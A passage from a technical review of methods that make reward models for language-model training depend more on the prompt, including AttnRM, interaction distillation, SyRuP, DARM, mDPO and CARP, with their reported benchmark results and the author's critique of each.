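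According to the appendix, the procedure concentrates on contexts of more than 300 tokens. The appendix doesn't specify whether the procedure applies attention pressure to all of a shorter prompt or applies none. This matters for preferences that depend on a brief instruction, such as a request for a three-line summary.

### What AttnRM improved

Dou and colleagues trained reward models for one pass over HH-RLHF, then tested them on preference pairs from other sources: WebGPT, which contains answers to questions with web references; SHP, which comes from Reddit; and the two halves of the RMB benchmark. They compared AttnRM with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and LSAM, which adjusts training to label quality. Neither of these two methods targets the model's use of the prompt.

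| Method | WebGPT | SHP | RMB helpful | RMB harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.21% | 52.05% | 56.24% | 66.68% | 58.80% |
| LSAM | 60.79% | 52.94% | 57.41% | 67.92% | 59.77% |
| WARM | 62.55% | 53.19% | 57.03% | 67.41% | 60.05% |
| AttnRM | 62.59% | 53.97% | 58.08% | 68.31% | 60.74% |

AttnRM improves accuracy on every test set, by about two points on average, though the paper reports no error bars. WARM achieves almost two thirds of that gain without any pressure on the model to use the prompt, so higher accuracy on these sets is weak evidence that a reward model has started to do so. Combining AttnRM with WARM gives 60.90 percent accuracy, barely more than AttnRM alone.

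They also used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts for each task and could declare a tie. The AttnRM policy beat a policy trained with a standard reward model by 38 wins to 22 on helpfulness prompts, 36 to 20 on harmlessness prompts, and 62 to 29 on summaries of Reddit posts.

Dou and colleagues attribute the large margin on summaries to summarization requiring more attention to the context. This is plausible, since nobody can judge a summary without the original text. But for this task they told GPT-4o to consider potential harm and negative effects on users and society, and didn't mention accuracy or completeness, so the result doesn't show that the summaries follow the posts more closely.

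An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared several versions with a standard reward model. The win rates below leave out ties. "In distribution" prompts come from HH-RLHF, and "out of distribution" prompts come from two other datasets.

| Version | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity term only | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Strength term only | 56.1% | 62.0% |
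| Both terms, no verifier | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, Llama-3.1-8B as verifier | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Both terms, GPT-4o as verifier | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The ordering agrees with the method's reasoning, but the samples are small. The full method's in-distribution figures average two 100-prompt dialogue tests, with 74 wins, 42 losses and 84 ties in total. Without the verifier, there were about 42 wins, 31 losses and 127 ties. The full method's lead over the standard reward model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the verifier's contribution of 6 points in distribution and 2 points out of distribution could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was also both the verifier in the best version and the judge of the results, but as verifier it only marked segments, so it had no direct way to pass on its preferences.

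Too much pressure to attend to the prompt hurt performance. Dou and colleagues got win rates between 55 and 58 percent at the smallest and largest values of β they tried, 0.01 and 2. They explain that with a large β the reward model gives too little weight to the quality of the response, and they write that its policy then does worse than one trained with a standard reward model. But none of the win rates they plot is below 55 percent, so they must either be describing a setting outside the plots or overstating the decline.

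### Whether the attention moved

The loophole in the formula would matter if training had used it, and the paper's attention plots are the best evidence that it mostly didn't. They show where the end marker's attention goes, after the softmax, on pairs from RMB, which the models had not seen in training. Averaged over the layers, the shares are:

| Part of the input | Standard | AttnRM |
|---|---|---|
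| Marker at the start | 42% | 29% |
| Context | 13% | 33% |
| Marker between context and response | 33% | 23% |
| Response | 12% | 15% |

The context's share of attention more than doubled, and it rose in every group of layers. If the model had only raised all its scores together, the two columns would be the same. The whole increase came from attention that had gone to the two markers, so the response didn't lose any.

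How much that increase matters depends on what the markers were contributing. In many language models the first token is an "attention sink", a position that receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token's value vector has a much smaller norm than those of other tokens, so attention to it adds very little to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink as a gate, because when a head puts 90 percent of its weight on a value vector near zero, only the remaining 10 percent is left to carry information from the rest of the text.

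If the start marker in these reward models behaves this way, AttnRM opened the gate from 58 to 71 percent, and more of the context's content reached the end marker. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate the output. The marker between context and response may be such a sink, since it can hold a summary of the context. Moving attention from that marker to the context might only replace the summary with the original words.

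### Attention and influence

An attention weight determines how much of a value vector enters the sum, but it doesn't measure the vector's size or what later layers do with it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) instead proposes measuring the length of the transformed vector after multiplying it by its weight. By this measure, a token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 10 contributes more (0.5) than one with a weight of 0.30 and a vector of length 1 (0.3). Neither of AttnRM's terms includes the value vectors, so a reward model could attend more to the context while reducing the context's contribution.

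The closest experimental evidence comes from a method that is almost the reverse of AttnRM. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) added a penalty that lowers attention to chosen words and checked whether the model stopped using them. In one task, a classifier had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, using labels the researchers had built from the pronouns. A simple model put 99.2 percent of its attention on the pronouns and was right every time. After training with the penalty, it put 0.8 percent of its attention on them and was still right 99.2 percent of the time. A model trained without the pronouns was right only 66.8 percent of the time, so the penalized model was clearly still using them.

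That model didn't mix information between words before the attention step, so neighbouring words can't have carried the gender. Pruthi and colleagues found that when they blocked such mixing, models tended to enlarge the vectors of the words with low attention, which offsets the small weights. But in a sentiment task with an irrelevant sentence added to each film review, a strong penalty cut the simple model's attention to the review from 48.4 to 8.7 percent, and accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 percent, about the level of guessing.

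These experiments show that low attention doesn't mean low influence. AttnRM would fail in the opposite way, with high attention to the context but little influence from it, which Pruthi and colleagues didn't test. Their classifiers could predict the labels correctly only by using the pronouns, so training strongly favoured getting round the attention penalty. Training a reward model creates no comparable pressure to shrink the context's contribution, unless the context adds noise on pairs where the responses alone settle the preference. For those pairs, shrinking it would lower the Bradley–Terry loss and leave the attention bonus intact.

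Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and that the weights often failed to match other measures of a word's importance. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the alternative weights don't perform as reliably as the ones a model learns. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, isolated what they call the efficient part of attention and argued that it has a causal role in the output on tasks that require contextual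 information.

None of these positions implies that raising attention is useless, but they do imply that AttnRM has to be judged by the scores it gives. The paper's evidence is the same two edited conversations it used against the standard model. When the request changed from a plant-based diet to environmental impact, AttnRM's score for the diet advice fell from 2.89 to 1.57, whereas the standard model's score had barely fallen. When the user asked for "a few more laptops", AttnRM's score for the gaming laptops hardly moved, from 1.37 to 1.41, whereas the standard model's score had jumped.

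Both results are in AttnRM's favour, but they come from only two conversations and are again scores of single responses, which a shift common to all responses could explain. Preference reversals would be a much better test. Dou and colleagues had run one on their standard model, which followed only 19 percent of the reversals, but they report no corresponding figure for AttnRM. (Several of them later worked with Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DARM*, on a method that applies the pressure to the reward itself.)

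### Copying attention from a teacher

AttnRM specifies how much total attention the context should get, but not which words of the response should connect with which words of the prompt. *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the reward model to imitate a detailed attention pattern from another model.

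Zang and colleagues see two gaps in how a standard reward model processes text. It handles the two responses separately, so no word of one can attend to a word of the other. Attention also runs in one direction, so each position can attend only to itself and what comes before it. They blame this second restriction for the model's neglect of the prompt. It blocks attention to *later* tokens, although they write that it prevents interaction with preceding ones. The end marker and every word of the response can attend to the whole prompt, but the model cannot reprocess the prompt in light of the response, for instance to give more weight to "for children" once a page of equations has appeared.

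The teacher is DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model that attends in both directions. Zang and colleagues first trained it on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. For each preference pair, the method then works as follows:

1. The teacher reads a single sequence made up of the prompt with the chosen response, followed by the prompt with the rejected response. Its attention weights form a table with four blocks, for attention within each half and from each half to the other.
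2. The reward model processes the two halves separately, as usual. The method takes its queries and keys and computes the weights that they *would* give if every position could see every other, including positions in the other half.
3. An extra loss term measures the distance between the reward model's simulated weights and the teacher's real ones, in the last layer of each model, and training reduces it together with the Bradley–Terry loss.

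Both sets of weights come after the softmax, so raising every attention score equally doesn't change them, and because the target is fixed, training doesn't reward raising the scores without limit. The trained reward model doesn't use the simulated weights when it scores a response. It again reads one response at a time and in one direction, so the teacher can influence the result only through the changes training made to the model's ordinary weights. Scoring therefore needs no extra computation, while training takes about 5 percent longer per batch.

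Zang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF in this way. Its average accuracy over RMB and the four parts of RewardBench, another benchmark of preference pairs, was 68.08 percent, compared with 64.83 percent for a standard reward model and 66.92 percent for the best rival method. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 61.42 to 67.23 percent. The gain on helpfulness in RMB was only 0.4 points.

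The ablations suggest that the content of the teacher's attention matters. With a DeBERTa teacher that had not been trained on SNLI, average accuracy on RMB was 56.5 percent, no better than the standard model's 56.7. If imitating any attention pattern were enough, for example because it discourages overfitting, this teacher should have helped too. Policies trained with the full method won 63 percent of decided comparisons with the standard model's policies, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the blocks for attention within each half lowered this to 55 percent, while removing the blocks for attention between the halves lowered it only to 61 percent.

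Zang and colleagues conclude that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the two responses. But the blocks within each half also include attention from the response to itself, so the ablation can't separate better use of the prompt from closer reading of the response. SNLI consists of short sentence pairs, and training on it teaches a model to notice when two texts agree or conflict. That skill helps with checking an answer against a question, but less obviously with spotting that one phrase in a long conversation determines how technical the answer should be.

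### A separate channel for the system prompt

An ordinary reward model divides its attention among the prompt, the response and the markers. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) train a reward head that attends only to the system prompt. The head is a small network on top of a language model whose weights stay unchanged. It takes its queries from the user's request and the response so far, and its keys and values only from the system prompt. Its attention weights therefore add up to 1 over the system prompt, however long the response becomes.

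The head combines information from the system prompt with the model's state and scores each possible next token. A response's reward is the average score of its tokens, and training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on about 65,000 preference pairs. This design guarantees that the head attends to the system prompt, but again doesn't guarantee that the prompt affects the reward, because a further small network merges the two sources and could learn to disregard the information from the system prompt.

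In each training pair, the rejected response is a reasonable answer to the same request but follows a different system prompt. In one example, the system prompt asks for lunchbox notes built around a child's favourite characters and hobbies. The chosen response has notes for a young astronaut and an aspiring superhero, while the rejected one offers general encouragement and moral lessons. General quality poorly predicts these labels, so training on them pushes the head to use the system prompt, which training on HH-RLHF rarely does.

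SyRuP uses the reward while the language model is writing. At each step it takes the model's ten most likely next tokens and chooses among them by adding three quantities: the model's own score, the reward head's score, and a contrastive signal. The contrastive signal is the change in the model's own score for a token when the real system prompt replaces a neutral one, and it requires no training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a language-model judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they met the system prompt:

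| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3.25 |
| With the reward head | 3.43 |
| With the contrastive signal | 3.68 |
| With both | 3.95 |

The reward head helps, but on its own it adds less than half as much as the untrained signal. Kim and colleagues also compared their design with a head that reads everything as one sequence and with one that has no direct access to the system prompt. The three designs differed most clearly when the reward head was used alone and less once the contrastive signal was added, so much of the final result doesn't depend on the separate channel.

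Kim and colleagues also ran a check similar to a prompt swap. The benchmark has several system prompts for the same user request, each with its own marking criteria, so they rated each answer by the criteria of the *other* system prompts as well. The plain model's average fell from 3.25 to 3.12 and SyRuP's from 3.95 to 3.58. SyRuP's larger drop means that its answers fit their own system prompt more specifically. But SyRuP still leads by 0.46 points when answers are rated by the other prompts' criteria, compared with 0.70 when they are rated by their own. About two thirds of its improvement therefore remains under the other criteria, either because the criteria overlap or because the answers are better in general.

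SyRuP did especially well when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns. It satisfied the system prompt's rules in 25 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent for the plain model and 10 percent for GenARM, which guides the writing with a separately trained reward model. SyRuP's result comes from the reward head and the contrastive signal together, so it doesn't show how much the head contributed.

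The design best suits important context that developers already keep separate, such as system prompts, or could keep separate, such as user profiles. In an ordinary conversation, the sentence that makes one response better than another may be anywhere in the user's messages. A head that read the whole conversation as its separate memory would still have to find that sentence, a task AttnRM assigns to its verifier.

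## How can training make the reward itself depend on the prompt?

Training can target the score itself, whereas AttnRM raises the reward model's attention to the prompt. In some preference pairs, the quality of the responses depends only weakly on the context. Liu and colleagues show that such pairs encourage a reward model to ignore the context, which makes it less accurate. To counter this, their method, DARM, adds a term to the training loss that favors scores that depend on the prompt.

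### The quantity in DARM's extra term

DARM maximizes the conditional mutual information between the context and the predicted reward, given the response:

I(R; X | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y)

This has the same form as the context dependence of a preference, with the score R of a single response Y in place of the label. It measures how much knowing the prompt X reduces uncertainty about the score of a given response. If a reward model ignores the prompt, the response alone determines the score and the information is zero. If the response could have come with either of two equally likely prompts, and the model scores it differently under each, the information is 1 bit.

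The exact quantity does not measure how far apart the scores are. An ordinary reward model always returns the same score for the same input, so H(R | X, Y) is zero, and scores of 2.00 and 2.01 under the two prompts give 1 bit, just as scores of 2 and −2 do. A usable training term has to blur the scores, for instance by treating them as noisy readings, so that a difference of 0.01 counts for little. It also needs several prompts for the same response, and ordinary preference data supply only one.

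Liu and colleagues report that DARM's reward models score more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both on data like the training data and on other data. They also report that policies trained with these reward models are better aligned. In ablations, they found that every component of the method was necessary.

DARM's stated aim leaves open which pairs the term acts on, and so whether its pressure is uniform or selective. The term might act on every pair, only on pairs whose preference depends on the prompt, or only on the weakly dependent pairs, since those cause the neglect. The last option would distort the reward on pairs such as fluent text and gibberish.

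### Telling the true prompt from a false one

A common way to estimate the mutual information between prompts and responses is to train a contrastive model to tell a response's original prompt from a different one. If the model does better than chance, prompts and responses share information.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, use such a contrast to train a language model that serves several objectives at once. Its input includes a list of weights, for example for helpfulness and harmlessness. With an earlier method, the answers written under different weights had heavily overlapping rewards, so the weights didn't control the answers well. Xie and colleagues therefore keep the request and the answer, replace the weights with other randomly drawn ones, and train the model to make the answer more probable under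 its true weights. (Gradients flow only through the false weights, which keeps the model from overfitting to its own answer.)

The same loss works for prompts. With a true prompt x, a false prompt x′ and a function f that rates how well a prompt and a response go together, it is

loss = −log [e^(f(x, y)) / (e^(f(x, y)) + e^(f(x′, y)))] = −log σ(f(x, y) − f(x′, y))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with one response and two prompts instead of one prompt and two responses. With m false prompts, the denominator has m additional terms, and log(m + 1) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is at most 1 bit with one false prompt and 3 bits with seven. Xie and colleagues omit log(m + 1), which makes the bound much looser but doesn't affect training.

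For example, the response might be a three-line summary of an article. The true prompt asks for three lines, and the false prompt asks for a full report on the same article. The reward model's own score serves as f.

| Stage of training | Score, true prompt | Score, false prompt | Loss | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0 bits |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.55 bits |
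| End | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 bits |

(The last column assumes that every example in the dataset looks like this one, because the bound applies to the average loss.)

Used this way, the contrast estimates the mutual information between prompts and responses. The data determine that quantity, and training only makes the score better at detecting it. Estimating DARM's quantity, I(R; X | Y), requires a second network, often called a critic. It takes a score, the response and a prompt, and predicts whether the score was computed under that prompt. The false prompts must be ones that could plausibly have come with the response. If they are drawn from anywhere in the dataset, the critic can succeed by matching the prompt's topic to the response's, without using the score.

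### The same contrast with images

Researchers had already used this kind of contrast for models that answer questions about images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities give an implicit reward,

β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the model under training and π₀ the model it started from. They trained Bunny, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images. Then they repeated the training with all the images removed. The second version did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a benchmark that checks answers about images for invented details. The preference training had evidently got little from the images.

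The mDPO method adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first term keeps the question and the chosen answer fixed and contrasts the original image with a damaged version, made by randomly cropping less than 20 percent of the original. The damaged image should fit the answer less well but still resemble the original, so that telling them apart takes some attention to detail. The second term, a "reward anchor", pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above zero, because ordinary DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, even though it lowers the rejected one's more.

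| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3 billion | None | 2.11 | 58% |
| Bunny, 3 billion | DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| Bunny, 3 billion | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | None | 2.19 | 57% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

Wang and colleagues credit much of this to the image contrast. Some of it may come from less complete answers, since on another benchmark Bunny's answers covered 74.1 percent of an image's objects with DPO but only 67.4 percent with mDPO. Still, domain experts who compared the two versions of Bunny on MMHalBench judged mDPO's answer at least as good in 89 percent of cases.

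*MCM-DPO* (2025), a method for describing images on web pages, extends the contrast to the text around the image. It also has terms that change two things at once, such as the image and the response. Those terms put less pressure on the model to use the context. If the preferred response comes with the right image and the rejected one with the wrong image, the model can get the comparison right from the responses alone.

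### A term that depends only on the prompt

Adding a function g(x) of the prompt to every score doesn't change any reward gap, but it can make the scores look far more dependent on the prompt. In the summary example, suppose the rejected response was a full report. The table compares three reward models on both responses.

| Reward model | Summary, three lines requested | Report, three lines requested | Summary, report requested | Report, report requested | Loss on the swap |
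|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Follows the request | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ignores the request but adds g(x) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 |

The third model adds 1.5 to both scores under the first prompt and subtracts 1.5 under the second. Its loss on the swap is as low as the loss of the model that follows the request, but it still scores the summary higher when the user wants a report. DARM's quantity, I(R; X | Y), has the same problem if the term computes it from single scores. If the two prompts are equally likely, anyone who knows the response can tell from the third model's score which prompt was used, so the quantity is 1 bit, the maximum here, even though the prompt doesn't affect which response scores higher.

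Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make the same point in *Poolwise* about tests that move a response from prompt x to another prompt x′. Adding g(x) to the reward changes each such comparison by g(x) − g(x′).

How easily training can exploit g(x) depends on the estimator. With a separate critic it is easy, because g(x) lets the critic identify the prompt from the score. If the score itself serves as f, it matters how training draws the false prompts. If they come from the same pool as the true ones, the prompt that asks for a report is false in some comparisons and true in others, and a g(x) that lowers the loss when it is false raises the loss when it is true. In the third row, g(x) lowers the loss to 0.05 when the user asked for three lines, but the same g(x) gives a loss of 3.05 on a response written for the other prompt. The average is 1.55, much worse than the 0.69 of a model that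 ignores the prompt. In general, a response-only score plus a g(x) can't bring the average below 0.69, because the loss is a convex function of the difference between the two scores and the differences in g(x) average out to zero.

This protection disappears if the false prompts look different from the true ones, for example because a language model wrote them or because they are blank. The reward model can then learn to give low scores to blank or machine-written prompts, whatever the response. *mDPO* has a similar weakness, since its cropped images appear only on the losing side.

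An experiment with captions shows how readily a model learns this sort of cue. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models made of a frozen vision-language model and a small linear scoring layer. When they used human captions as the chosen responses and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones, the reward model was right on only 36 percent of pairs in a benchmark, well below chance. The two groups of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the training rewarded all of these differences.

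DPO-style methods have some built-in protection. Their implicit reward comes from probabilities, which add up to 1 over all responses, so the model can't raise the implicit reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. But this implicit reward also leads to an error in the derivation of mDPO-style losses. The full reward is the formula given earlier plus β × log Z(x), where Z depends only on the prompt. This extra term cancels when the loss compares two responses to one prompt, but not when it compares one response across two images, because the two values of Z differ. mDPO-style losses omit the term in both cases. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) traces two faults to this omission: models attend too much to images that contain little information, and reason too little about images with complex visual clues.

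Scores from ordinary reward models often differ widely between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six public reward models to score the responses in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers. Between 34 and 64 percent of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses. Some of this variation must come from what the responses to a prompt have in common, rather than from g(x) in the strict sense, because much of the pattern remained when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Even so, a training term that only rewards variation in scores between prompts would encourage more of what these models already have in excess.

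One remedy is to give g(x) a correct value. If labellers have rated each response on a fixed scale, training can make the scores match the ratings, so shifting all the scores for one prompt raises the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on small reward models, using an older dataset in which average ratings differ between prompts. They trained models with and without a loss term for each prompt's average rating, then kept the highest-scoring 30 percent of responses across all prompts. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The models without it were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent accuracy against 75.3. A correct g(x) therefore helps in choosing data across prompts, but it doesn't make preferences more sensitive to the request.

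To affect preferences, a training term should compare the reward gap between two responses under the true prompt with their gap under the false prompt, since g(x) cancels within each gap. The term then needs a target for the gap under the false prompt. The random-prompt test of Mao and colleagues has the same difficulty, because the right gap is unclear when both responses are off topic. *RRM* (2024), which adds artificial training examples to separate quality in context from features such as bold type, labels some of its examples as ties. Treating two off-topic responses as a tie would set the target at zero.

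### When the false prompt suits the response

The contrast also works only if the response fits the true prompt better than the false one, which is often not the case. For example, "I can't help with that" answers a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a computer virus equally well, and "Hello! What can I do for you today?" fits both "hi" and "good morning". Researchers call such examples false negatives, because the loss treats a good match as a bad one.

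If exactly the same refusal occurs with many prompts, the comparisons largely cancel out. The bomb request is the true prompt in one comparison and the false one in the next, so the best the reward model can do is score the refusal equally under both. But refusals usually differ slightly in wording, so a network can satisfy the loss by memorizing which wording came with which request.

The loss also has a larger gradient for generic responses, such as refusals and greetings, than for ordinary ones. The gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.5 when a response scores the same under both prompts, and about 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher under the true prompt. Once the reward model has learned the easy comparisons, the gradient from each refusal or greeting is therefore about ten times as large as the gradient from an ordinary response. Leaving out generic responses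 can reduce the damage, but someone has to identify them first.

Drawing the false prompts at random makes it unlikely that they suit an ordinary response. A summary of an article on glaciers won't do as a pancake recipe. But such comparisons are so easy that they teach little. Li and colleagues show mathematically what a reward model learns from random mismatches. In their case the mismatched response was the caption of another image, and the ideal score is

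log(p(y | x) / p(y)), plus a constant

which measures how much likelier the response is with this prompt than in general. It is a measure of topic. An accurate and an inaccurate description of the same two horses can get the same score. Swapping prompts instead of responses leads to the same formula, except that the constant may differ from response to response.

A prompt swap compares the same response under two prompts, so any bonus for the response's length cancels, just as the prompt-only term g(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model could therefore rank the swapped pairs correctly by checking the topic, rank most of the preference pairs correctly by favouring length, and never learn to prefer a short response when the user wants three lines.

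Li and colleagues' experiments agree with the mathematics. A reward model trained only on mismatched captions got 99 percent of its training pairs right but did worse on the benchmark than it had before training. They had more success with captions that differed from the correct one in a single fact. For instance, they changed "two brown horses beside a red fence" to a blue fence, which kept the length, style and topic the same. Results were similar for generated images. Training on mismatched images gave 52.7 percent accuracy on a benchmark of image preferences, no better than always guessing the more common label, while training on images with one planted error gave 56.0 percent. They edited the responses, but a developer could edit a prompt in the same way, for example by changing "three lines" to "thirty lines".

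Another option is to find existing prompts that are close to the original but don't mean the same thing. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) does this to build tests for reward models. It retrieves other instructions from the dataset and keeps only those whose similarity to the original falls within a set range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The upper limit excludes near-duplicates, which the original response would also fit. The limit doesn't help with refusals and greetings, because they fit even very different prompts.

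### CARP: predicting the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, do without false prompts. Their method, CARP, starts from the idea that if a response really addresses a prompt, it should be possible to work out from the response what the prompt was. They measure this as follows:

1. They collected 20,000 prompts with one response each and had three large language models write one more response apiece, so that every prompt had four.
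2. They represented each prompt by the internal state of Llama-3-8B at the prompt's last token. They represented each response by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's state as a few active features, 192 in this case.
3. They trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's representation from the response's. The squared error of the prediction, s, is their "semantic alignment score". In spite of the name, a *lower* value means that the response reveals more of the prompt.

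Training on four responses per prompt is meant to remove the effect of style. Features the responses share probably come from the prompt, while one response's wordiness or flattery doesn't help the decoder and averages out. To test this, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite good responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7 percent of cases. The figure was 83.3 percent for a decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each, so varying the responses to each prompt helped more than adding prompts.

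The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

where k sets the strength of the new term. For a given pair the two errors are constants. They don't alter the direction in which the pair pushes the reward model, only how hard it pushes. Suppose the reward gap is already 1. Without the new term, the strength of the push is 0.27. If the chosen response reveals more of the prompt and the term equals −2, the strength rises to 0.73. If the chosen response reveals less and the term equals +2, it falls to 0.05. Training thus concentrates on pairs in which people preferred the response that reveals more about the prompt.

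CARP avoids both weaknesses of the prompt swap. Some prompts are hard to predict from any response, but this raises both errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as would any other term that depends only on the prompt. CARP also uses no false prompt, so it avoids the problem of a false prompt that happens to suit the response.

CARP's weakness is that a response can reveal the prompt without answering it well. A response that just repeated the question would probably get a very low error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may favour responses that are on topic but factually wrong. When they used the decoder to pick between the chosen and rejected responses in 300 preference pairs, it picked the chosen one 48.7 percent of the time, which is about chance. They take this as a sign that the error provides information that human labels lack. But their theoretical argument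 for CARP depends on chosen responses having lower errors in most cases, and in the training data the difference was slight.

The published settings also suggest a blunter method than the formula does. For the larger of their two reward models, k is 64,000, and the difference in errors exceeds 0.005 in about 7 percent of the training pairs. A difference of 0.001 already makes the term 64, next to which a reward gap of a few points hardly matters. If the errors enter the loss without rescaling, many pairs push at nearly full strength and many others hardly at all, and CARP works mostly as a filter on the training data. (The term is off during the first of two passes, so every pair gets its normal weight once.)

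Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They also adapted RRM to their setup, which meant improvising a way to handle its ties. These are the results for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the best-performing value of k:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
| Hard chat | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
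| Safety | 89.73% | 80.95% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
| Overall | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

The overall gain of 3.6 points comes from reasoning and hard chat, while chat and safety get slightly worse. The reasoning gain is hard to attribute to better use of the prompt, because both responses in a reasoning pair normally address the same problem and one gets it wrong. With a two-billion-parameter model, CARP raised overall accuracy from 72.46 to 74.54 percent, while RRM reached 75.51 percent.

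In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues lengthened good responses in two ways: one version kept to the question and the other drifted slightly off topic. The standard reward model scored the version that kept to the question higher in 50.0 percent of cases, which is chance, and CARP did so in 64.2 percent. This is the most direct evidence that CARP makes the reward depend more on the prompt, although it tests only whether a response stays on topic. The effect on selected answers was small. When each reward model was used to select the best of eight answers, CARP's selections were about 3 percent shorter than the standard model's, and their win rate against GPT-4 was the same, or 1.6 points higher after a correction for length.

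### Refusals and the safety threshold

CARP's drop in safety comes from refusals, which also caused problems for the prompt swap. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and labellers prefer "I can't help with that" to a set of instructions. The instructions reveal almost all of the prompt while the refusal reveals almost none of it, so the refusal has the larger error. This makes the new term strongly positive and reduces the push to nearly zero, so the reward model learns little from a pair that should teach it to prefer the refusal.

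Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005. About 7 percent of the pairs exceed this margin, and they get the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The threshold only partly solved the problem, since safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points in the larger model and 4.2 in the smaller one. If a chosen refusal's error is only 0.004 larger than the rejected response's, the term stays on and the pair still loses most of its weight.

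With this exception, CARP applies to every pair, so its pressure is close to uniform. If anything, the threshold spares pairs whose preference depends on the prompt rather than pairs whose preference doesn't. "I can't help with that" is the better response to a would-be burglar and the worse one to somebody who wants a pancake recipe, so few preferences depend on the prompt as much as this one. On such pairs, CARP either weakens what the model learns from the preference or, above the threshold, leaves that learning to the same loss that lets ordinary reward models neglect the prompt.

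## How can training target only the preferences that depend on the prompt?

Applying pressure selectively requires an estimate of how much the preference in each training pair depends on the prompt. DARM's stated aim doesn't include such an estimate, and CARP's threshold depends on how well each response reveals the prompt, not on how much the preference depends on it. A developer can get an estimate by comparing two models or by examining the reward model during training. Alternatively, the developer can skip the estimate and build examples in which the prompt determines the label.

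### Measuring what the prompt adds to one example

Suppose a developer trains two models to predict which response people preferred. One reads the prompt and both responses, and the other reads only the responses. On a pair that neither model saw in training, the information that the prompt supplies about the label, in bits, is

log₂(probability of the label with the prompt) − log₂(probability of the label without it)

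If the model given the prompt assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.9 and the responses-only model assigns it 0.5, the prompt supplies 0.85 bits of information. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.88, it supplies 0.03 bits. Comparing the two explanations of why the sky is blue might give the higher value, and comparing fluent text with gibberish might give the lower one.

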